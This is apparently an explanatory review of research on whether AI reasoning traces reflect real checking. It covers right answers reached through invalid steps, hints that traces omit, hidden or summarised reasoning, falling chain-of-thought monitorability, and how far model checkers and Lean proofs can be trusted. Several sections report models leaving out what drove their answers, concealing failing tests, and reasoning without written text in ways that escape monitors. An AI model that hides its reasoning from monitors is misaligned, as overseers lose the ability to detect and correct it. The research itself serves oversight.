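The benefit was clearer on an artificial addition task where the researchers could control the length of the reasoning. The new method scored a point lower than the forward-only judge on the shortest problems, but 56.5 to the other judge's 46.6 on the longest. This fits the idea that errors become harder to trace as they spread, although both judges did badly on the longest problems.

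Later steps can also show that an apparent error was only a tentative idea. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, judges misidentified the step containing the error in 37.6 percent of cases when they saw only the text so far, and in 15.7 percent when they also saw the later steps.

The first error matters less in a long reasoning trace than in a finished solution, because the final answer doesn't depend on most of the trace's wrong steps. A judge that stops at the first error may have found an idea that the model later abandoned.

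### Right answers with invalid steps

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5 percent of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems contained an error, compared with 18.8 percent for MATH, 32.2 percent for OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH. These solutions came from older models, and the counts depend on human judgement of what needs justifying.

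In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided that dependence by using problems whose solutions a program can check. Checking ordinary mathematics by program requires translating the argument into a formal language for a proof checker. The paper's problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. One problem gives facts about the manatees in a salt marsh and the organs of each manatee, and asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. The generator records which quantities each result depends on, so the program can check whether every step uses the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

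The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million of these problems. The problems needed at most 15 operations, and every training solution was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems of each length.

| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces among these with no fault in form or arithmetic |
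|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

The last column counts traces that look correct unless the reader compares them with the problem. None of the invalid traces that reached correct answers contained an arithmetic error, so a reader who rechecked only the arithmetic would have approved them.

However, nearly half of the traces in the 31.6 percent were counted as invalid because the program couldn't parse them. In one, the model defined a quantity as lower-case u and then wrote a capital U. About 16 percent of the right answers came with traces that had no fault in form or arithmetic but still misused the problem.

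Most of those right answers were coincidences. Of the 384 such traces at 23 operations, 234 used a wrong input that did not change the value, and another 119 later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are much more common here than in ordinary mathematics because there are only 23 possible values and many zeros.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures to frontier models, which are far larger and are trained on much more varied data. Their small model also wrote each solution straight through without checking it. The rise in the figures with difficulty may transfer better than the figures themselves, since it also appears in ProcessBench.

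The same team showed that a trace can help a model even when it is partly unreadable. They trained one model on traces in which the first 30 percent of the sentences were scrambled together. None of its traces passed the program's checks, but it solved 75 percent of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25 percent for a model trained to answer without a trace. Another model, trained on traces from unrelated problems, correctly answered 82 percent of problems within the training range. The model without a trace answered 88 percent correctly, so the unrelated traces evidently did not help.

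### Gaps in competition solutions

Some solutions are wrong because they omit part of the required proof. Pandit and colleagues examined one solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then stated it as general, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open judge, accepted both solutions.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found similar shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American university students. Models used subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer look proved. Pandit's team also included Putnam problems, and their results suggest that unsound steps were still common in somewhat newer models. The experts rejected 780 of the 1,860 steps, for gaps as well as errors, and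 only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

A careful reader can find a gap in the model's written reasoning, and the gap weakens the argument whatever caused it. The model may have guessed the answer from small cases, recalled it from a published solution, or just argued carelessly, and the text usually doesn't show which.

### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

One way to study omissions is to add a hint to the prompt, so that researchers know what influenced the answer. They ask a question without the hint and then with it. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, they check whether the trace mentions the hint as a reason for the change.

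Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and others put it in a supposed answer key or grading system. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

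Models acknowledged the hints in 69.7 percent of cases, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate had little to do with the number of parameters it uses per token. Models acknowledged 79 percent of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 54 percent of suggestions from a professor and 36 percent of references to an earlier answer.

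These rates depend heavily on how the traces are judged. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models. It gave a rate of 82.6 percent overall, and 97 percent for the professor's suggestions, compared with 54 percent under the first method. A trace can easily mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer, and the phrase search counts those traces too.

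Some of the traces that don't mention the hint may also have left nothing out, because the hint had no effect on the answer. The reference to an earlier answer changed the model's choice in only about 11 percent of runs, and a few of those changes would probably have happened anyway, since small changes to a prompt can alter an answer. This problem would lower the measured rate of acknowledgment most for the weakest hints.

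Young found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, had reported 39 percent for the same model and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young used more explicit hints and different judging criteria, and the model may have changed between the studies, so neither R1 figure should be read as a fixed property of the model.

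Many acknowledgements of the hint appeared only in the reasoning trace. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most mentions of a hint.

None of this work tested mathematics specifically. On a hard calculation, a model may need to write out its working, which would make it harder for a hint to decide the answer unnoticed. The nearest evidence is a study of 445 logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A helpful hint would also be harder for a reader to detect, because it leads to the right answer.

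### What a reader can detect

A trace can mislead a reader in three ways, and reading it closely reveals only some of them.

| Case | Example | What a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning with a right answer | A model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s. | The error, by checking the step |
| Valid reasoning that did not produce the answer | A model recalls that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, then writes that 50 pairs of 101 make 5,050. | That the argument is sound, but not that the model already had the answer |
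| Reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer | The prompt contains an answer key with the number 9. The model writes that x² − 13x + 36 = 0, so x is 4 or 9, and chooses 9. | The unexplained choice, but not the reason for it |

The third case is harder to detect if the model invents a plausible reason for preferring 9, because the choice then appears to have an explanation. A reader who can see the prompt might suspect that the answer key influenced the choice, but confirming this requires running the model again without the key. Checking for the second case requires forcing an early answer or altering the derivation, as in the experiments described earlier.

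## What can be measured when frontier models hide or skip their reasoning

Most of the experiments described so far used open-weight models, which researchers can download, because outsiders can't read or restart the full traces of the leading closed models. By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave most users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, and many applications showed only the final answer. This is why closed models seemed to check hardly anything in ThinkARM's profile.

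Developers can read their own models' full traces. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors the traces whenever its staff use GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write that a developer might keep traces from everyone else because competitors could train their own models on them and because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information.

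### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a model working on the earlier divisor problem writes 35, recounts, gets 45 and then confirms 45 three times. A summary might read "I factorised 3,600, counted 45 divisors and checked the result." Someone labelling the summary would find only one mention of checking, even though the trace contained several checks. They also couldn't count the correction, because the summary omits the wrong first answer. Deleting the clause about checking wouldn't show whether the checks affected the answer, because the model never used the summary to reach it.

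The table shows which of the earlier measurements outsiders can still make when they see only a summary.

| Measurement | What it requires | Possible with only a summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that verifies | The complete trace | No |
| Correction rate | Every answer in the trace, in order | No |
| Causal importance of a step | The complete trace, and a way to restart the model partway through | No |
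| Answer readable before the model writes it | The model's activations | No |
| Accuracy with and without reasoning | A way to turn reasoning off | Yes, if the provider offers one |
| Effect of a hint on the answer | Control of the prompt | Yes, but not whether the trace mentions the hint |
| Errors in the final solution | The final solution | Yes |

Basu and Chakraborty could test closed models only because they removed sentences from the visible solution, which may differ greatly from the hidden reasoning.

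### Mathematics without written working

The clearest evidence that frontier models need less written reasoning comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

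One of their tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take these students about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests got beyond about 6 minutes. For comparison, AIME allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. These times show how long students would need, not how long the model took, and Astra may not solve every 40-minute problem this way.

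This kind of test puts a lower limit on how often written reasoning matters. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems when it can write first and 30 when it has to answer at once, at least 60 of its 90 right answers depended on the chance to write. If a newer model solves 90 with writing and 80 without, that minimum falls to 10. The true number could be higher, since a model may solve different problems under the two conditions. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's answers in mathematics depended heavily on its reasoning traces. For a model like Astra, researchers would have to use much harder problems to show the same dependence.

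A missing check therefore becomes harder to interpret. If a model answers 45 to the divisor problem without showing any working, it may have recalled the answer, counted once, or counted in two ways that agreed. With a closed model, the trace may also have contained a check that the summary left out. A decline in written checking from one generation of models to the next would not alone show that models check less.

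Outsiders can still plant a wrong result in the user's message, as Tsui did, to measure how well any closed model resists errors. As in the earlier tests, though, a correct final answer doesn't show that the model noticed the error.

### Why models need to write less

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without a trace. They also studied controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace should contain. They found that a model reasons better without a trace if its base model has lower perplexity, which means it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

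They call both properties imperfect proxies for how informative a trace is, which seems right, because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its real working. But they conclude that traces will probably become less informative as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without a trace. Models with lower perplexity tend to be newer and to differ in other ways, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the effect is due to perplexity alone.

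The evidence on controllability is more mixed. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had little control over their traces, and less after more post-training (the stage that includes reinforcement learning) or when they reasoned for longer. The November study qualifies the finding that models had little control. AISI likewise found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for ordinary use. Someone who asks a mathematics question doesn't normally tell the model to leave out its checks, so checks are probably missing more often because the model can do without writing them down than because it can control its trace.

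Architecture could matter too. A "looped" model runs some of its layers several times for each token, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models, both called Ouro, on eight tasks. When the number of loops went from four to eight, changes in how well a reader could monitor the trace did not correlate significantly with changes in its length (correlations of 0.25 and 0.17). This is some evidence that more looping can affect what a trace contains without making it shorter. But with only 32 comparisons, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

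News reports have described GPT-6 Astra as a looped model. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the model's less informative traces to its greater capability rather than its architecture. Outsiders can't test that explanation without knowing the architecture and comparing the model with a version that has a different one.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability, in the broad definition of AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), is how well someone can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That includes noticing mistakes, but most tests concern misconduct. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores it by having another model read the trace and predict something about the behaviour. The score multiplies two rates:

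score = share of positive cases the reader identifies × share of negative cases the reader clears

A reader that identifies 80 percent of the positive cases and clears 90 percent of the negative ones scores 0.72, while one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. In some of these tests, the reader judges the reasoning process, such as whether the model applied a particular theorem to a mathematics problem. These tests come closest to measuring whether a trace records a check.

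OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the score is significantly lower "across most output token lengths". Since this compares outputs of similar length, Astra's traces seem less informative even when they are no shorter than Sol's.

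OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies the findings. They come largely from tests in which the researchers told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. None of this measures how often Astra writes a check in ordinary mathematics, or how often such a check finds an error.

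### Evidence that traces can stay informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that reading traces is valuable for overseeing AI systems even though it misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* supports this. It found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that a reader with the trace did far better than one who saw only the model's actions and final output. Models also take longer to settle on an answer when problems are harder. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning may still need to write it out for a problem that takes several hours.

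Training can help too. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. They sample several traces for each problem and compare how probable an output is after its own trace with its average probability after all of them:

reward = (1 ÷ output length) × [log P(output after its own trace) − log(average P(output after each sampled trace))]

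Suppose the output is a single token, 45, and there are four traces. If 45 has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.3 after each of the other three, the average is 0.45 and the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If it has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is 0.

To test the method, the team first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which made them less informative. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

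| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The score recovered least in mathematics. On AIME it rose only from 3.628 to about 3.685, though the whole loss had been only 0.24 points on a four-point scale. The additional training used science questions, so it may have transferred less well to mathematics. Accuracy on AIME held steady or improved.

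A longer trace isn't necessarily more informative. A separate coding experiment started with a model whose traces concealed that its programs failed some tests. A reader caught 1.4 percent of these failures before the new training and 37.4 percent afterwards. Rewarding the model just for writing more produced traces of about the same length, but the reader caught only 3.9 percent of the failures.

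A model gets little or no reward for answering a problem it reliably solves, so the training gives it little reason to write down a check that confirms its answer. The reward for the answer is also the same whether the trace derives 45 or only states it. The coverage rating would detect a missing derivation, but not whether the model used one that was present. Anwar and colleagues report that their training also made the reasoning affect the final answer more, which is better evidence that the traces became better records of the computation.

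### Omissions from traces that the model needs

If a model can't get the answer without writing, its trace might seem certain to contain whatever decided the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that it isn't. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the answer without one. Then they added or removed one piece of information in the prompt and estimated how many of the answers it had influenced:

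minimum share influenced = (rate with the information − rate without it) ÷ rate with the information

For example, if a model reaches the right diagnosis 50 percent of the time when given the patient's sex and 40 percent of the time without it, then sex influenced at least a fifth of its right diagnoses. On a difficult medical task, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the right answers that needed a reasoning trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

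These were small models (from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families), and the main tasks were not mathematical, but the explanation would also apply to mathematics. A model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's sex affects the diagnosis in a single internal step. The earlier answer key example could work the same way if the equation were hard enough that the model had to write out its solution.

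Bürger and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that an influence will show up in the trace if processing it takes enough consecutive steps. If they are right, a full recount of the divisors of 3,600 should usually appear in the text, but noticing that 3,600 is a square, and so can't have an even number of divisors, might not.

### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators, which they selected from 21 candidates. The table's last column gives a possible use of each indicator for judging mathematical checks.

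| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Use in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full traces and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Measuring correction rates and whether the model needs its trace |
| Naturalness | A rating of how easily a person can follow the trace | Finding out whether a person could follow a check |
| Faithfulness | Results from a range of tests | Finding out whether written checks match the computation |
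| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that monitoring misses | Measuring the share of wrong answers that a judge misses |
| Uplift | How much better monitoring works with the trace than without it | Measuring how much the trace helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones |

Uplift would be especially useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. If a judge does equally well with the final solution alone, the trace doesn't help that judge, however many checks it contains.

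Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the three reports all five indicators, but at least one of them has reported each indicator. The figures come mostly from private tests that outsiders can't repeat, so Davies and Bearman recommend another audit, by evaluators inside the companies or by an independent organisation. Publicity alone may not keep traces informative, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and still released the model.

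In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests and the code for computing the score. Outsiders can use them on any model whose traces they can read. It is less clear how ready such methods are for formal oversight. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, and a second person re-rated seven of them. The two raters disagreed on only two of the seven, including trace monitoring, where the second rater was more cautious.

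Other proposals concern how much a model could do without writing out its reasoning. draganover asks developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace changes with perplexity. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning an architecture allows without written text. As a simplified example, a model that runs 60 layers once per token can chain together at most 60 layers of calculation before it writes something, while one that runs them four times can chain together up to 240. This measure gives an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, so a developer would also need to report results like AISI's to show how much of that capacity the model can use on real problems.

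## How much a check should raise trust in an answer

A passed check is evidence that an answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the check passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two rates with how often the model was right before the check.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and then checks them all. The check passes 76 of the 80 right answers (95 percent) and 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70 percent). Of the 90 answers that pass, 76 are right, so a pass raises confidence in an answer from 80 to about 84 percent. If the check passed only 4 of the wrong answers (20 percent), a pass would raise confidence to 95 percent.

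The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate for right answers ÷ pass rate for wrong answers)

A confidence of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right. A pass from the weak check multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or 1.36, and a pass from the better check multiplies them by 4.75. Even if the weak check passed every right answer, a pass would raise confidence to only 85 percent, compared with 84 percent now.

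Repeating the weak check may not help much either. Three passes would raise confidence to 91 percent if each run made its mistakes independently, but leave it at 84 percent if every run made the same mistakes. Failing the weak check is more informative than passing it. Of the answers that fail, 4 are right and 6 are wrong, so a failure lowers confidence to 40 percent.

The checks in ordinary traces seem to be at least as weak as this one. Kang's team found net correction rates of roughly 7 to 19 percent, so the models kept most of their wrong first answers. If a model with those rates gets 80 percent of its first answers right and never abandons a right one, a first answer that it keeps after checking is right only 81 to 83 percent of the time.

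### Measured pass rates

Pandit and colleagues report how often each of their judges passed entirely correct solutions to competition problems and how often it passed flawed ones. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to these rates, first for a model that is right 80 percent of the time and then for the benchmark's 200 solutions, only 42 of which were entirely correct.

| Judge | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Confidence after a pass, starting from 80% | Starting from 21% |
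|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 98% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 9% | 97% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 20% | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 41% | 90% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 80% | 83% | 25% |

GPT-4.1 passed more of the right solutions than GPT-5 did, but it also passed four fifths of the wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a solution was right. The last column shows how much trust after a check depends on how likely the solution was to be right beforehand. Even after GPT-5 approved a solution to one of these very hard problems, there was about a one in five chance that it contained an error.

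These rates are for 2025 models and olympiad-style proofs, and judges may do better or worse on other material. The figures in the second column are rough because they are based on only 42 correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training, cites a model that passed 33.6 percent of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. Its approval would raise confidence in an answer from 80 to 91 percent.

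### Checking one's own work

A model's approval of its own answer should usually raise trust less than its approval of another model's answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks, including grade-school problems and AIME. They defined a checker's gain as the share of the answers it passes that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented case, the gain is about 4 points for the weak check and 15 for the better one.

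Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checks by other models in their family, and most from checks by models in other families. More accurate solvers also tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers. Self-checks added almost nothing for Qwen3 and the distilled R1 models, the strongest families in the study.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already done their checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of the distilled R1 models' outputs, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed the errors it can detect, most of the remaining errors are ones it can't, so asking it to check again is unlikely to reveal them.

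The comparison between families isn't entirely fair, though. When a strong model checks other families' answers, many of them come from much weaker solvers. Those answers contain more errors to remove, and the errors are probably easier to spot.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) controls statistically for how readily each model passes wrong answers in general and how readily other checkers pass each solver's wrong answers. Even with these controls, all six models tested were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. This is good evidence that the bias is real, though its size may differ in mathematics because the questions were about medical images.

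*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that training can improve a model's self-checks. But users can't tell whether a particular model has had enough of this training unless its developer publishes how often its checks pass right answers and how often they pass wrong ones.

### Why a second opinion can add little

Suppose two checkers each pass every right answer and 20 percent of wrong ones. How much the second checker adds depends on whether it passes the same wrong answers as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept something false:

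both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second checkers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers make exactly the same mistakes. The results for the invented pair follow.

| Correlation | Wrong answers that pass both checks | Confidence after both passes, starting from 80% |
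|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 97% |
| 1 | 20% | 95% |

One check alone gives 95 percent, so a second checker that shares all the errors of the first adds nothing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. This was more common for models from the same developer, and also for more accurate models. So although better models make fewer mistakes, another good model is more likely to miss the ones they make.

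Choosing a checker from another model family did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims, and used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

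According to the formula, the effect was so small because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from the two models' individual error rates. Pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related. The models judged fixed claims, not each other's solutions, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that models are lenient toward their own answers. But an accurate checker from the solver's family is probably a better choice than an inaccurate one from another family.

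The study also offers a way to expose some bad checkers without an answer key. A tester can ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If the model accepts both claims, it must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they must share an error. The test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

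### Agreement among repeated answers

Another common check is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. 53 graduate students collected the answers from three GPT-4.1 models, sampling each question 50 times.

When GPT-4.1 answered the GPQA science questions, its most common answer was right 48 percent of the time. At least 80 percent of its samples agreed on 77 percent of the questions, and on those the most common answer was right 52 percent of the time. Such strong agreement should have raised confidence by only about 4 percentage points. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when that model reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was right 58 percent of the time overall and 72 percent of the time when agreement was that strong.

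Agreement tracked correctness better on AIME than on GPQA, perhaps partly because a GPQA question has only three wrong options, so unrelated errors often coincide. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so two solutions are unlikely to reach the same wrong number unless their errors have a common cause.

In the divisor problem, one such common cause is forgetting that the exponent of 2, 3 or 5 in a divisor can be zero, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 instead of 5 × 3 × 3 = 45. If a model tends to make that mistake, 50 samples might agree on 16.

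Models from different companies can also agree on a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, about twice as many as chance would predict. Ding notes that some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are. The GPT-4.1 models don't write long reasoning traces, so agreement between models that do may be stronger or weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

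### Testing equations as the model writes them

A checker that isn't a language model is much less likely to share the solver's errors. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, attached a computer algebra program to three open models while they solved 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics. The program finds completed equations in the model's text and tests whether the two sides are equal, substituting numbers for any variables. If they aren't, it stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty equation, and adds a sentence with the two unequal values and a request to redo the step.

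Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.0 percent for the best of the three models, from 45.2 to 48.2 for the second, and from 23.4 to 24.8 for the third. The models wrote only 6 to 7 percent more tokens. The improvement came almost entirely from answers in which the program had flagged an equation, as expected if the corrections caused it.

This method catches a false equation such as 5 × 3 × 3 = 35 if the program finds it in the text. It doesn't catch 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, because the arithmetic is right and the mistake is in the choice of numbers. It also misses errors in prose, misreadings of the problem and poor strategies.

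A clean pass is therefore weak evidence that the final answer is right. With the checker running, the weakest model got 24.8 percent of its answers right, and the checker flagged nothing in about 78 percent of all its answers. Even if every right answer passed, at most 32 percent of the answers that passed were right.

A flag doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, either. The program would have flagged more than half of the best model's ordinary answers, produced without any corrections, yet 62.4 percent of all its answers were right. At least 15 percent must therefore have been both flagged and right. In those cases, either the model recovered from a mistake by itself or the flag was a false alarm. A false alarm can happen when the program mistakes an equation to be solved for a claim that its two sides are always equal.

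### What a formal proof checker guarantees

The strongest available check is to verify a whole proof in Lean, a proof assistant in which people or models write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that human proofs skip obvious steps, whereas Lean requires all of them.

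Lean passes almost no wrong proofs, but it rejects a great many sound arguments because they leave out steps. A rejection may therefore be only weak evidence that an argument is wrong. If a proof passes, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, unless Lean's kernel has a bug.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of this. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no accompanying paper to read, only Lean code.

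Nobody can read 17 million lines closely, but the proof could be checked without doing so. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day later, the volunteers and developers behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, say they have full confidence in the proof. They checked that the statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid.

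Sutherland (2026) describes some of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, including one that assumes the theorem. Two independently written kernels also accepted the proof, so a bug in Lean's own kernel could let a false proof through only if both of the others had a corresponding bug.

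None of this depends on how Claude found the proof. The proof would be just as sound if the reasoning trace were full of empty checks or left out what really led Claude to the argument.

### Why someone still has to read the statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime. Lean will correctly accept a proof of the trivial claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers.

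This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had examined carefully. The community put that statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The release also contains three theorems about related functions, with statements of its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros of the functions that the hypothesis isn't about. Replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would make those statements false, so there would be no valid proof for Lean to accept. But Lean can accept a proof when a slip makes the statement too weak, like the missing word "prime".

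In an earlier, less clear-cut case, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October 2026 that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem in OpenAI's Lean proof was weaker than the one the company had announced. According to Anthropic's own paper, AI models wrote its Lean proof, other copies of those models reviewed it, and the company also left the comparison with the printed version to AI models.

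That doesn't cast doubt on what Lean checked. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the printed one, and copies of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way. A mathematician can compare the two statements without following the proof, so having a person check this takes fairly little time.

### What to ask for

A user who has only a numerical answer should look for a test that doesn't depend on how the model got it. For an equation, the user can substitute the solution back in. For the divisor problem, a short program can divide 3,600 by every whole number from 1 to 3,600 and count how many divide it exactly. If the model writes the program, the user should read it, because the model may have misread the question both when answering it and when writing the program.

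Many problems have no such test. For those, the next best check is to have other accurate models solve the problem without seeing the first answer. Asking the original model whether it is sure should raise trust much less.

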